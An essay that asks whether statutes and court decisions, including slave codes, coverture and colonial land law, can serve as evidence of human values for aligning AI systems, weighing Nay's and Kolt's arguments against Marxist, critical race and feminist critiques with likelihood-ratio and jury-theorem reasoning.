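# Can legal records serve as evidence of human values? Unjust law and the need for a filter

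## What legal records are, and what it means to call them evidence of values

Legal records are the written output of a legal system: its constitutions, statutes, regulations and published court decisions. They include many rules that almost everyone now thinks unjust. In December 1662 the General Assembly of Virginia, then an English colony, enacted that every child born there would be "bond or free only according to the condition of the mother". English common law had usually presumed that a child took its father's status. Encyclopedia Virginia's *Negro womens children to serve according to the condition of the mother* (2020) explains that the act reversed this presumption. Slaveholders could then add to their workforce through the children of the women they owned, including children they had fathered themselves. The Assembly passed the act through its ordinary legislative process.

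Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on appropriate values, look to law as a source of those values. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) argue that rules from legitimate institutions in democratic societies could guide AI systems much as they guide people and companies. A related idea is to treat statutes and court decisions as a record of what people value, and to have an AI system learn those values from the record. The Virginia act is a problem for that idea. Perhaps most people in Virginia did value hereditary slavery, or perhaps the act shows only what slaveholders wanted. Or perhaps legal records are good evidence of values in general but need a normative filter, which is a rule for deciding which parts of the record count as evidence, and how much. Choosing between these answers requires settling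 what a law is evidence of.

### Statutes, cases and good law

A statute is a written rule that a legislature enacts. Case law consists of court decisions, which judges publish with their reasons and which count in later disputes. A precedent is an earlier decision that later courts follow or must explain departing from. Kolt and colleagues define precedent in relation to later cases with identical or similar facts or legal issues. This leaves judges some discretion, because a court can "distinguish" a precedent by finding that its facts differed in a way that matters.

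Statutes and cases are often most informative when read together. In 1818, Justice Colcock opened his opinion in *Gregg v. Thompson*, a case in the Supreme Court of South Carolina, with a 1740 act that made Black people "absolute slaves" and personal property. He then turned to the section that barred them from buying and selling on their own account. The act gives the rule, and the opinion shows that a court was still applying it seventy-eight years later.

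A legislature can repeal a statute, and a court can overrule a precedent by declaring that it no longer states the law. *Case law*, a reference entry on American practice, lists haste and departure from principle in the earlier decision as possible grounds for overruling. Law that has been neither repealed nor overruled is good law, which LawShelf's *Cite Checking* defines as law that is still operative and on which one may base a legal argument. A higher court can undercut a decision years later, so lawyers check whether a case is still good law before they rely on it. American lawyers use commercial services such as Shepard's and KeyCite for this, and ICLR's *Judicial consideration* explains the same exercise for English law. "Good" here means only "in force", so a slave code was good law as long as nobody repealed it.

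### Slave law

According to the historian Lee B. Wilson, South Carolina's colonists treated enslaved people as chattels (movable property) first by custom and only later by statute. The fullest statute came after the Stono Rebellion, an uprising of enslaved people in 1739. The South Carolina Encyclopedia's *Slave Codes* describes the resulting act of 1740 as the basis of slavery in South Carolina until 1865 and an influence on slave codes throughout the South.

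In the act, transcribed by UNB Libraries, the assembly declared all Black, Indigenous and mixed-race people, and their descendants, to be slaves for ever, except for people already free and Indigenous people at peace with the colony. Children took their mother's status, as in Virginia. A person who claimed to be free had to sue through a guardian, who had to prove the claim because the court presumed slavery. If the claim failed, the court could order corporal punishment for the claimant. An enslaved person found off the plantation without a written ticket or a white companion faced up to twenty lashes. One who refused examination by a white person, and then struck that person, "may be lawfully killed".

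The same legislators also wrote that "natural justice forbids" condemning anyone unheard, whatever their condition, and gave this as a reason for trying enslaved defendants before two justices and a few local freeholders. So even this act contains, a few clauses away from the rule on killing, a moral principle that most people today would accept. Anyone sorting the legal record into just and unjust laws has to decide whether to classify whole acts, sections or individual sentences.

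The British Empire and the United States abolished slavery by different routes. In *Somerset v Stewart* (1772), an English court held that an owner could not forcibly remove an enslaved man from England to sell him in Jamaica, but slavery continued in the colonies for another sixty years. Parliament's abolition act received royal assent on 28 August 1833. Its preamble, given in full in the Irish Statute Book's *Slavery Abolition Act 1833*, describes freeing the enslaved as "just and expedient" and, in the same sentence, calls for reasonable compensation to the people who had been entitled to their labour. The West Indian planters received £20 million, according to King's Collections. Slavery formally ended on 1 August 1834, when children under six became free. Everyone older became an "apprenticed labourer" who still had to work for the former owner until 1838 at the latest, or 1840 for agricultural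 workers. Apprenticeship ended early, and IALS (2021), the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London, dates freedom in the British Caribbean to midnight on 31 July 1838.

The *Slavery Abolition Act 1833* is no longer in force either. An annotated text of the act shows that Parliament repealed every section except the twelfth in 1890, as part of a general tidying of the statute book, and repealed the twelfth in 1998. In the United States, slavery ended through civil war and then the Thirteenth Amendment to the Constitution, which the states ratified in December 1865 and which still allows forced labour as a punishment for crime.

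### Coverture

Coverture was the common-law doctrine that merged a wife's legal identity into her husband's. The English jurist William Blackstone gave the classic statement of it in *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765), writing that "the very being or legal existence of the woman is suspended during the marriage". He derived most of the specific rules from this idea. A husband could not make a contract with his wife, since he would be contracting with himself. She could not sue over an injury without his agreement and his name on the claim. Her personal property became his outright, and he took the rents and profits of her land during the marriage. Blackstone thought the husband's old power to beat his wife in moderation was now in doubt, but he reported that courts would still let a man restrain her liberty for "gross misbehavior". He concluded that these disabilities were mostly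 for her own protection and benefit.

Blackstone presented his account of coverture as a report of long-standing English practice. The National Constitution Center's introduction to Blackstone disputes this, arguing that coverture had varied by place and over time, and that he selected among existing principles to produce a new synthesis that narrowed what wives could do. American treatise writers then copied whole sections of his work, and his version passed from the treatises into state law and local practice.

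Legislatures gradually dismantled coverture through the Married Women's Property Acts. Mississippi passed one of the earliest in 1839, and it dealt largely with wives' ownership of enslaved people. New York followed in 1848 with a broader act. In England, Parliament let wives keep their own earnings in 1870, and in 1882 let them hold and dispose of property as if they were single.

### Colonial law

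In 1823, the United States Supreme Court decided *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, a dispute over land in what is now Illinois and Indiana. According to the University of Minnesota Law Library's *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, Thomas Johnson had bought the land from the Piankeshaw in the 1770s, William M'Intosh bought it from the federal government in 1818, and Johnson's heirs sued and lost. In the Court's opinion, reproduced in University of Chicago Press' *Johnson & Graham v. M'Intosh*, Chief Justice John Marshall relied on the doctrine of discovery, under which the European government that first reached a territory gained title to it against every other European government, along with the sole right to acquire the land from its inhabitants. Native nations kept a right to occupy and use their land but could not sell it to whomever they chose.

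Marshall openly distinguished the law he was applying from what justice might require. He wrote that the court had to examine both the "principles of abstract justice" and the principles "which our own government has adopted." He explained that Europeans had needed a rule to keep them from fighting one another over the continent, and that the religion and character of its inhabitants had served as "an apology" for claiming superiority over them. The Supreme Court has never overruled the decision.

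British colonists treated Australia as *terra nullius*, or nobody's land, and the doctrine had been central to Australian law since 1788, according to the Australian Dictionary of Biography. In 1982 Eddie Mabo and four other Meriam people, from the Murray Islands in the Torres Strait, went to court to assert their right to their land. Queensland argued that the land had become the Crown's when the colony annexed the islands in 1879. On 3 June 1992, in *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)*, the High Court of Australia ruled for the islanders by six judges to one. Justice Gerard Brennan called the old doctrine a "fiction" with "no place in the contemporary law of this country", as quoted in the Australian Constitution Centre's *High Court Case Study* (2023). In 1993 Parliament passed the Native Title Act, which allowed Indigenous people throughout Australia to claim traditional rights to unalienated land,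 according to Founding Docs.

Colonial governments also imposed whole codes. British officials drafted the Indian Penal Code in the 1830s, and an unelected legislative council enacted it in 1860. Its section 377 criminalized "carnal intercourse against the order of nature". India kept the code after independence in 1947. Its Supreme Court did not strike down section 377 as it applied to consenting adults until 2018, and a new code replaced the old one in 2024. For more than seventy years, an elected parliament left in force a rule that foreign officials had written. This makes it harder to say whether the rule is evidence of Indian values than it would be if the code had ended with colonial rule.

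### Collective and considered values

A society's collective values are what its members, taken together, hold to be good, bad, owed or forbidden. Those members include people the law barred from lawmaking, so in colonial South Carolina the views of enslaved people count as much as those of the planters.

Considered values are the ones people would stand by after reflection, with the relevant information and without fear or self-interest distorting them. The idea owes most to the American philosopher John Rawls, who in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) asked which of our everyday moral judgments deserve weight when we build a theory of justice. He set aside judgments that people make hesitantly or with little confidence, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain one way or the other. The rest are "considered judgments", in which a person's capacity for moral judgment is most likely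 to work undistorted. Rawls thought these were much the same conditions we would want for good judgment on any subject. He also thought considered judgments were open to revision. People compare them with general principles and revise either side until the two fit, a state he called reflective equilibrium.

Rawls's test concerns how someone reached a judgment, so applying it doesn't require already knowing whether the judgment is correct. A Virginia legislator who owned people and voted in 1662 to own their children as well stood to gain from his vote. That alone makes the vote poor evidence of considered values, though it may still be decent evidence of what he wanted.

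A public's collective values at a given time can differ from its considered values, even where everybody has a say. A frightened public may overwhelmingly support a harsh emergency law and regret it five years later. The law would then be a reasonably accurate record of collective values at the time, but it would be a bad guide to what the public values on reflection.

### Evidence, authority and obedience

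Discussions of unjust law tend to conflate three questions: whether a law is evidence of values; whether it has authority, in the sense that its being law gives people a reason to do what it requires; and whether a particular person should obey it, all things considered. Ordinary cases are enough to distinguish them.

A rule that traffic keeps to the left has authority, and drivers should obey it, but it carries almost no information about values, since a country that wants to avoid collisions could just as well have chosen the right. The Virginia act of 1662 has no authority over anyone now, and nobody should do what it required, but it may still be evidence of something. A law can also have authority without requiring obedience in every case. Kolt and colleagues give the example of breaking the speed limit in a medical emergency, which the public and lawmakers implicitly accept without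 losing respect for speed limits.

Kolt and colleagues ask whether AI systems should give effect to unjust laws. They leave open the old philosophical disputes over whether a sufficiently unjust law is law at all and whether citizens have a duty to obey an illegitimate authority. But they hold that a robustly aligned system will not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. This addresses whether a system should obey unjust laws, but not whether those laws are evidence of human values. A developer could build a system that refuses to carry out any slave code and still give it a distorted picture of what people care about by training it on the codes as a record of human values.

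### How much a law can show

The likelihood ratio is the standard measure of how strongly evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. An invented example shows how this applies to law.

Imagine 200 societies. In 100 of them most people endorse a certain rule, and in the other 100 most people do not. Suppose that legislatures enact the rule 80% of the time where most people endorse it and 20% of the time where they do not. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 20, or 4. Now pick one of the 200 at random. Before looking at its statute book, an observer should put the chance that most people there endorse the rule at 50%. If the rule turns out to be on the books, the society is one of 100 that have enacted it (80 from the first group and 20 from the second), and the chance rises to 80%. The general formula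 is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

so odds of 1 to 1 become 4 to 1.

Next suppose that the people who must live under the rule have no say in it, and that rulers enact it 60% of the time whether or not most people endorse it. The ratio is 60 divided by 60, or 1. Of the 120 societies with the rule, 60 come from each group, so the observer's estimate stays at 50%. Even though courts enforce the rule, its existence is no evidence of whether most people endorse it.

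A ratio can also fall below 1. Legislators might write a rule down mainly where custom has failed to secure it. If they enact the rule 30% of the time where most people endorse it and 60% of the time where most do not, finding it enacted should lower the observer's confidence that most people endorse it from 50% to about 33%.

Repeated laws count as separate evidence only to the extent that they were adopted independently. If two legislatures in the same society enact the rule independently, and each statute has a likelihood ratio of 4, the combined ratio is 16, which raises a 50% prior to about 94%. If the second legislature merely copied the first, its statute adds nothing, and the probability stays at the 80% reached with the first statute alone. Dozens of American treatises and state laws repeat Blackstone's version of coverture, so treating each as separate evidence of what Americans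 thought about marriage would count one English jurist many times.

The same law can be strong evidence for one claim and worthless for another, because the ratio depends on the claim. The Virginia act is strong evidence that the colony's legislators expected to benefit from hereditary slavery. It is weaker evidence about whether most people living in Virginia endorsed it, and almost no evidence about what any of them would have endorsed on reflection. The act is also evidence that Virginians disagreed. In its opening words, the assembly gave as its reason that "some doubts" had arisen about the children of English fathers and enslaved mothers. Six years earlier, a committee of the same assembly had concluded that Elizabeth Key, one such child, ought to be free.

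The percentages in the example are made up, and nobody has good measurements of the real ones. Most disagreement about law and values is in effect about how large these ratios are, for which laws, and for whose endorsement.

### Legal text in AI training

AI systems already learn from legal records, mostly without anyone having settled such questions. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict very large amounts of text. Kolt and colleagues report that pretraining datasets contain extensive collections of case law, legislation and legal treatises. *Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022) is a public collection of about 256 gigabytes from 35 sources. The model learns to predict whatever a collection contains, so unless someone has labelled or removed it, an opinion that enforces a slave code counts the same as one that strikes down a discriminatory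 law.

Post-training is the later stage in which developers shape how the model behaves, using examples, ratings or written principles. This stage involves little law, and people choose it deliberately. Kolt and colleagues note that developers write specifications that require models to comply with applicable law. They also note that the AI company Anthropic included principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in its original constitution for its model Claude, but not in the revised version. A developer who picks that declaration over a colonial penal code has already applied a normative filter, even if nobody wrote it down.

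## The case that law is the best available record of shared values

The mirror thesis, the idea that a society's law reflects its customs and values, is much older than AI, and many scholars now reject it. The writers who want AI systems to learn from law mostly defend a narrower claim, that the legal record has serious flaws but every other record of shared values is worse.

### Savigny, Holmes and Durkheim

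In 1814 the German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny published *Of the Vocation of Our Age for Legislation and Jurisprudence*, a pamphlet against a proposed civil code for all the German states. He argued that law grows much as a language does, and that a people's shared convictions produce customs, which jurists later develop into a technical body of rules. He eventually called the source of law the *Volksgeist*, or spirit of the people.

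Savigny is of limited help in reading values from statutes, because he trusted custom and distrusted legislation. Borrowed law was also awkward for him, since he spent much of his career on Roman law, which German courts had taken over from an ancient foreign empire. He answered that trained jurists represent the people in legal matters. If so, the law may show the convictions of jurists better than those of anyone else.

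In "The Path of the Law" (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. called law "the witness and external deposit of our moral life", a line modern writers like to quote. Jack Boeglin's *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026) cites it to support the view that law expresses a society's ethics. But Holmes offered the line as a concession before advising students to separate law from morals and to look at law as a "bad man" would, who cares only about what the courts will do to him. He also complained that courts kept repeating rules long after the reasons for them had disappeared. Such rules may show what people once believed without showing what they believe now.

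The French sociologist Émile Durkheim turned the idea into a research method. In *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893) he wanted to know how far shared beliefs held different societies together. Nobody can observe that directly, so he used law as a sign of it. He separated penal law, which punishes, from law that only restores the earlier position, such as by making someone pay for damage. He argued that an act is a crime because it offends strong and widely shared feelings. Penal law should therefore show what those feelings are, while law of the second kind, such as a rule about late deliveries, shows much less. He knew that law and custom could diverge, but he thought this exceptional.

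The distinction between kinds of law is useful, but South Carolina's slave act of 1740 is a problem for the method. The act's whipping penalties may accurately reflect how frightened the planters were after the Stono Rebellion, but they cannot reflect feelings shared by the whole colony, since most of its people were enslaved.

### Nay's argument from democratic law

*Law Informs Code* (John Nay, 2023) gives the most developed version of this case as it applies to AI. Developers who train a system by rewarding it have to put a value on each action it might take in each situation (a "state-action pair"). They can't list every pair, so a deployed system will meet situations they never considered. Nay thinks contract law and related doctrines can help the system work out what its own user wants, and that it should look to public law to learn what everybody else wants of it. He describes public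 law as a knowledge base of "democratically endorsed values ascribed to state-action pairs".

This description is appealing because law is specific. When a legislature bans the use of phones while driving, it marks a particular act in a particular situation as bad and shows how legislators weighed a risk against a convenience. Few statements of moral principle are as detailed. Nay recognises that some rules, such as which side of the road to drive on, only coordinate people. He also grants that public law is mostly about what not to do, so it may be a poor guide to which goals are worth pursuing.

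Nay then needs a reason to think that statutes reflect the public's values. In *Aligning AI Agents with Humans through Law as Information*, an updated version of the argument, he takes one from the American law professor Richard McAdams. Legislators gain by passing laws that match what voters think and may lose their jobs if they guess wrong, so they follow the polls closely and learn which ones to trust. On this account, legislation is "a handy aggregation of the polling data", weighted by people with a strong incentive to read it correctly.

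Judges have to decide the real disputes people bring to court, and their published opinions show how general rules apply to particular facts. A developer can check a system's reading of a rule against what a court held or, if no court has ruled, against what legal experts think. Moral philosophy has no comparable procedure, and it has produced little data on how its theories work in practice.

The last part of the argument is that law changes. Nay thinks that society is probably more ethical than it was in earlier generations and probably has further to go, so he doesn't want to lock today's ethics into AI systems. Legislatures amend and repeal statutes as public opinion changes, and an AI system that followed current law would change with them. This deals with slave codes only if the system learns from current law, but a model pretrained on two centuries of court opinions has also learned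 from superseded versions.

Nay compares law with three other sources that developers use or might use: surveys, paid workers who label situations as ethical or unethical, and the developers' own beliefs. He argues that none of them has an authoritative way to combine many people's preferences into one result. He also objects that pollsters ask mainly about mainstream issues, seldom at the local level, and that their results depend heavily on wording and sampling. Labellers' judgements go out of date almost at once, and nobody gave the labellers authority to speak for others. Developers are remote from most of the people their systems affect. Reasonable people also disagree about which philosophical theory is correct, and there is no procedure for settling on one or for revising it later.

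These criticisms are fair, but the argument from McAdams partly undercuts the one about polls. If legislation is reliable because legislators read polls well, then polls must contain much of the information, and legislation adds the legislators' skill in weighing them. McAdams's argument also works only for people whose votes legislators fear losing. A South Carolina legislator in 1818 had an electoral reason to find out what white male voters wanted, but none to find out what enslaved people or the voters' wives wanted.

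Nay writes that law partly reflects "historically contingent political power", but that it offers the most legitimate picture of societal values available "if properly parsed". The updated paper suggests parsing it by weighting different parts of the law according to how well they express people's views, allowing for historical injustices that have kept some areas of law behind current opinion. Nay would also bring in ethics where the law is silent or prejudiced. His argument assumes democratic lawmaking, which excludes the Indian Penal Code of 1860. It is less clear how he would treat the laws of an American state that held regular elections and allowed slavery. He calls the weighting an open research area and offers no method for it, so his claim for law depends on a normative filter that he has not built.

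### Consensus and legitimacy

Jeffrey Johnston (2023) goes further than Nay in *A Case for AI Safety via Law*, proposing an "essential equivalence" between democratically developed law and consensus ethics. He sees both as human inventions for promoting wellbeing that contain values a society has settled on through reasoning and negotiation. He describes a legal system as a core of moral values surrounded by a large shell of detailed rules. The core, which gives the spirit of the law, often appears in the opening words of founding documents, such as the preamble to the US Constitution, which names justice, general welfare and liberty.

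Johnston adds the condition that, to be effective, democratic law should reflect the agreement of a significant majority of "those affected". A slave code plainly fails that test, and so does coverture if wives had no say in it. But if most of the people affected by a law agree with it, the law reflects their shared values almost by definition. It is hard to find out which laws meet the condition, and a statute book doesn't list them.

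Johnston's picture of a core and a shell has a related difficulty. He counts equality among the values in the Declaration of Independence of 1776, but adds in a footnote that equality and justice have only recently begun to apply to everyone. Slavery was legal in the colonies the signers came from. The detailed rules suggest that Americans in 1776 valued equality only for some people, so a reader who looked only at the core could be misled.

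Criminal and constitutional law mostly show what a society forbids, so Boeglin suggests that an AI system could learn what a society wants to promote from government spending and entitlements. A system might conclude from American budgets that society cares more about educating children than adults, and more about local sports teams than graffiti collectives. The first inference seems sound, but the second is shakier because sports teams can have wealthy owners who lobby for subsidies, while graffiti artists rarely have wealthy backers.

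He also argues that law is easier to learn than ethics, because lawyers agree about whether an act is legal more often than people agree about whether it is right. As a sign of this agreement, he cites figures showing that American federal appeals courts affirm over 90% of the district court decisions they review. Part of that agreement comes from rules requiring appeals courts to defer to trial judges on many points. Lawyers can also agree about what the law is without the public sharing the value behind it. In 1850, for example, any competent lawyer in Charleston could have confirmed that the law treated enslaved people as property.

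Kolt and colleagues base their case on legitimacy and mainly compare law with the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. Companies draft these with little public input, while people in a democracy can lobby their representatives, comment on proposed regulations and serve on juries, and officials often have to give reasons for their decisions. People may accept the resulting law because they support the institutions that made it, or because they accept its content.

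Accepting a law as legitimate is weaker evidence of shared values than agreeing with what it says. Someone who loses a vote on abortion or gun control may accept the new law as validly made and still think it badly wrong. Her acceptance is evidence that she values democratic procedure, not that she shares the value in the statute. A law's legitimacy is evidence of the content of people's values only so far as the procedure gave them a real chance to shape the result. Legitimacy may still be a good reason for an AI system to follow the law.

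Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound", meaning a minimum that other approaches should build on, and they say it will not solve every problem of safety or ethics. This minimum applies to how AI systems behave. They do not claim that the content of law is even a minimum account of what people value, and that claim would be hard to defend because the legal record includes the Virginia act of 1662.

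### Many minds

Another defence of law relies on the number of people who made it. A statute needs the votes of many legislators, and an old precedent has come before many judges. On this view, so many people are less likely to be mistaken than one person or a small team at an AI company.

The mathematics behind this thought comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose that a group chooses between two options by majority vote, and that one option is correct. Each member has the same probability *p* of judging correctly, votes sincerely, and judges independently of the others. If *p* is above one half, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. For an odd number of voters *n*, the probability that the majority is right is

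P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose those *k* voters. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right in 21.6% of cases and exactly two in 43.2%, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. If each voter is right only 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time with 101 voters and more than 99.9% of the time with 1,001.

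Applying the theorem to law requires a question with a correct answer, such as whether most people in a society endorse a rule. Dhammika Dharmapala and McAdams applied the theorem to legislation in a 2003 article that Nay cites. Suppose a legislature has 101 members who vote for a rule when they think most people endorse it. If each member is right 55% of the time, the legislature will enact the rule in about 84% of the societies where most people endorse it and about 16% of those where most do not. The likelihood ratio is a little over 5, so enactment would raise an observer's confidence that most people endorse the rule from 50% to about 84%.

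All of this reverses if *p* falls below one half. When each of the 101 members is right 45% of the time, the majority is wrong about 84% of the time. Enactment should then lower the observer's confidence from 50% to about 16%, and the majority in a larger legislature would be wrong even more often.

People who share a prejudice or an interest can easily do worse than a coin toss, which puts their competence below one half. An assembly of slaveholders may have judged quite accurately what their white neighbours wanted, but they had strong reasons to misjudge what most people in the colony endorsed, once the enslaved majority is counted.

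Independence matters just as much. Suppose the 101 legislators belong to three parties, none of which has a majority, and each party votes as its leader decides. The legislature then has, in effect, three voters. If each leader is right 55% of the time, the legislature is right about 57% of the time, and the likelihood ratio drops from above 5 to about 1.35. Legislators also trade votes, supporting a bill they dislike in return for help with another, and those votes don't reflect their judgement of the bill.

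The American law professors Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule doubt that the theorem gives much support to tradition or precedent. In "Due Process Traditionalism" (2008), Sunstein examined the idea that a long-standing practice deserves respect because so many people have accepted it. He objected that those people may never have considered the question now at issue, may all have had the same bias, or may have joined a cascade. In a cascade, each person goes along because earlier people did, so a practice with millions of followers depends on the judgement of a few.

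Precedent seems very prone to cascades. A judge who follows an earlier decision because it is binding adds no new opinion about whether it was right. Fifty opinions that enforce a rule of slave law because the first court did so amount to roughly one judgement, much like the treatises that copied Blackstone. Courts can avoid this by considering each question anew, but that means no longer following precedent.

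Vermeule made a broader attack in "Many-Minds Arguments in Legal Theory" (2009). He complained that people who use such arguments often don't make clear whose minds they are counting. He also pointed out that legal institutions tend to channel decisions through a few people, such as the judges on a high court, so the knowledge of a large population may never affect the result. His third objection, that the theorem favours many minds over one when most real choices are between large groups, bears directly on Nay's ranking. The theorem may well favour a legislature over a developer with strong opinions, but it gives no obvious reason to prefer a legislature of 101 to a careful survey of 1,001 people, who can answer for themselves and have no party leaders to obey.

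The many-minds argument is therefore strongest for a recent statute that legislators from rival parties supported for their own reasons, in a country where everyone affected could vote. Slave law and coverture are close to the opposite case.

### Whether there is a better source

An obvious objection to Nay is that law is not always humane or just, and that it varies between and even within countries. Critics who raise this accept that law partly expresses human values, but they see no reason to treat it as special when an AI system can also read history, novels and poetry, and observe how people behave.

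Nay replies that there is "no other comparable source" of knowledge about what a society as a whole prefers, though he has never claimed that law is always just. Boeglin similarly writes that law "might be the best we've got".

This argument has some merit. Legislators and judges have to decide who pays for a tenant's broken boiler, while a novelist can show what the tenant and the landlord each care about without settling the dispute. Legal decisions therefore give a detailed account of how a society has resolved conflicts between values. A developer who discarded all of them because some laws were unjust would lose information that is hard to find elsewhere. She would also still find injustice in other sources, because novelists, clergymen and newspaper editors in slave societies defended slavery too.

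But the best available source can still be weak. Suppose that on some question the likelihood ratio for law is 1.5, and the ratio for each of two other sources is 1.2. Law is the best of the three, yet it raises a 50% prior only to 60%. The sources can also be combined. If they are independent, the combined ratio is 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.2, or 2.16, which raises the same prior to about 68%. Nay himself treats ethics as a secondary source, so the dispute is partly about how much weight each kind of evidence should get.

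The ranking of sources may also depend on the question. For an obscure point of local planning, an ordinance may be the only evidence. If pollsters have repeatedly asked a representative sample about an issue, it would be odd to ignore the answers and infer opinion from a statute passed forty years ago. Whether a source is legitimate is a separate question from how well it reflects opinion. Nay and Boeglin both put legitimacy at the centre of their case, and an elected legislature does have a better claim than a company to decide which rules bind everyone, even if it has misjudged what most people think.

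Boeglin also answers the charge that law is flawed by arguing that people should reform it for everybody. He sees no reason to hold AI systems to different rules from the ones people impose on themselves. This is a reasonable position on what an AI system should obey. But reform doesn't remove old opinions from the law reports, so it doesn't settle what a system should learn from them.

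## The case that law shows who ruled, not what people valued

Nay's case for law is weakest where lawmakers had no reason to find out what other people wanted. Marx and many later writers have argued that law serves whoever holds power. Critics have also pointed out that countries copy much of their law from one another, and that a rule can be valid law even if nobody thinks it is good. Some of these arguments apply to admirable laws as much as to slave codes.

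### Law and class

In *The Communist Manifesto* (1848), Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels told the owners of capital that their jurisprudence was "but the will of your class made into a law for all". They also claimed that the ruling ideas of each age had always been those of its ruling class.

If only the claim about jurisprudence is right, law is an inaccurate record of what most people think, but an observer could still ask them. If ruling ideas also come from the ruling class, asking may not help much, because people will have absorbed their moral views from schools, churches and newspapers controlled by that class. Law might then closely match popular opinion and still be poor evidence of considered values.

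Marx and Engels imply that rulers enact the rules that suit them whether or not most people agree. On this view, the existence of such a rule is almost no evidence of whether people agree with it (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). They may still agree with it, as nearly everyone, including every ruling class, wants a law against murder.

By the same reasoning, a law that goes against the rulers' interests is more informative about what people valued. Suppose that landlords dominate the legislatures in an imaginary set of countries, and these legislatures cap rents 30% of the time where most people endorse a cap and 5% of the time where most do not. Rent caps would be rare, but finding one would be evidence of majority support, with a likelihood ratio of 6.

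After 1848, Marx saw the owners win revolutions without going on to govern directly, and he struggled to explain how a state they didn't run could still serve them. Later Marxists called the state "relatively autonomous", meaning that officials' interests partly diverge from those of the ruling class. Catharine MacKinnon, an American legal scholar, discusses this history in *The Liberal State*, a chapter of her book *Toward a Feminist Theory of the State* (1989), and complains that "relatively autonomous" only appears to take a position. If officials' interests do diverge, statutes are also harder to interpret, since a given law may show what the owners wanted or merely what officials wanted.

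### Race, sex and neutral-looking rules

A filter could remove the Virginia act of 1662 fairly easily, because the injustice is explicit in the text. Several American writers have extended the argument about power to rules that look neutral.

The philosopher Charles Mills did this by reworking the social contract, the idea that free and equal people agree to set up a society. In *The Racial Contract* (1997) he argued that the real agreement was among people who counted as white, who agreed to treat everyone else as less than full persons. During the centuries of conquest and slavery, lawmakers said so openly. Later lawmakers extended equal rights to everyone on paper, but Mills thought the arrangement survived through unofficial discrimination and a refusal to question who already owned what. *Revisionist Ontologies* accordingly treats white privilege that exists only in practice as part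 of the same political system as privilege written into law.

Mills also argued that the people who benefit from the arrangement learn to misperceive it, so they may sincerely believe that their laws treat everyone equally. Support based on that belief is not a considered value, because the supporters lack relevant information about what the laws do.

Cheryl Harris (1993), in *Whiteness as Property*, looked at how courts protect such an arrangement. In the 1930s her grandmother passed as white to get a clerical job at a Chicago store that did not hire Black people, and after some years she left because of the strain. White people came to rely on the access to jobs and other benefits that being white brought, and Harris argues that courts protected these expectations much as they protect property. The principle of respecting settled expectations doesn't mention race, but if the expectations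 formed under segregation, a court that respects them helps preserve segregation's results.

One of Harris's examples is *Mashpee Tribe v. Town of Mashpee* (1978). The Mashpee, a Native people in Massachusetts, sued to recover land that some of them had transferred to outsiders. A statute barred such transfers of tribal land without the federal government's approval, so the Mashpee had to prove they were a tribe. The court took its definition of a tribe from earlier cases, which required people of the same or similar race, united under one leadership, in a particular territory. The Mashpee had mixed with Europeans, people escaping slavery and other Native peoples over the centuries, and the jury and the court took this to mean they had lost their tribal identity. Harris replies that the Mashpee had always found their identity in their relationship to the land and their traditions, and that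 nobody let them define it for themselves. Someone who read only the statute would find a law protecting Native land, and the definition contains nothing openly hostile, yet the Mashpee lost their claim.

Derrick Bell (1980), in *Brown v. Board of Education and the Interest-Convergence Dilemma*, applied the same suspicion to a decision that is now widely admired. In *Brown* (1954), the United States Supreme Court ordered an end to state-mandated segregation in public schools. Black families had challenged segregated schools for a century, but courts had only ordered officials to make the separate facilities equal. To explain why the Court changed course, Bell proposed that Black people's interest in equality prevails only when it converges with the interests of white people, and that courts won't grant a remedy that threatens the status of middle- and upper-class whites.

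Several interests had converged by 1954. Lawyers for the federal government and the NAACP, the leading civil rights organisation, argued that ending segregation would help the United States compete with communist countries for support in the developing world. Black veterans had come home from the Second World War to discrimination and violence, and Bell thought fear of their disaffection might have influenced judges. Some white people also believed segregation was holding back industry in the South.

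By the 1970s, Bell argued, these interests had begun to diverge. In *Milliken v. Bradley* (1974), the Supreme Court limited the power of federal courts to combine a mostly Black city school district with largely white suburban ones. The Court relied on the tradition of local control over schools, both in that case and in a later one from Dayton, Ohio. Many people value local control, and the principle could in theory favour anybody, but in these cases it favoured white families who wanted to keep the schools as they were.

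Bell conceded that some white people had opposed segregation on moral grounds alone, though he thought there were too few of them to bring about reform. He also admitted that his evidence might seem insufficient. The law professor Aziz Huq also asks what Bell counted as an "interest". Bell wrote that racial justice, or its appearance, may sometimes be among the interests that courts consider important. If so, a court that follows interests may also be following values, and the theory rules out very little. If concern for justice doesn't count as an interest, Bell has to show that the justices acted on worries about the Cold War, and the lawyers' arguments show only that the justices heard about those worries.

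Even if Bell is right, his theory weakens law as evidence of considered values more than as evidence of collective ones. White people were a large majority of Americans in the 1970s, and Bell thought that large segments of the public rejected racial equality when it threatened white status. Judges who gave way to this resistance may have recorded fairly accurately what most Americans wanted. But these wants were largely self-interested, so they are a poor guide to considered values.

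MacKinnon accepts that law mirrors society and thinks this is what is wrong with it. She argues that the law "sees and treats women the way men see and treat women". In her view, judges try to be neutral by taking existing society as their starting point, so in a society that men dominate, a scrupulously neutral court helps keep men dominant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Jurisprudence* describes a wider view among feminist legal scholars that the law's judgements about women's worth do not match how women understand themselves.

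The US Constitution's guarantee of equality restrains governments but not private citizens. MacKinnon argues that most of women's subordination happens without any government act, often at home. Where men's dominance is effective enough, lawmakers don't need to impose it, so the statute book may contain very little open discrimination. Any filter that works by deleting unjust rules will therefore miss injustice that was never written into law.

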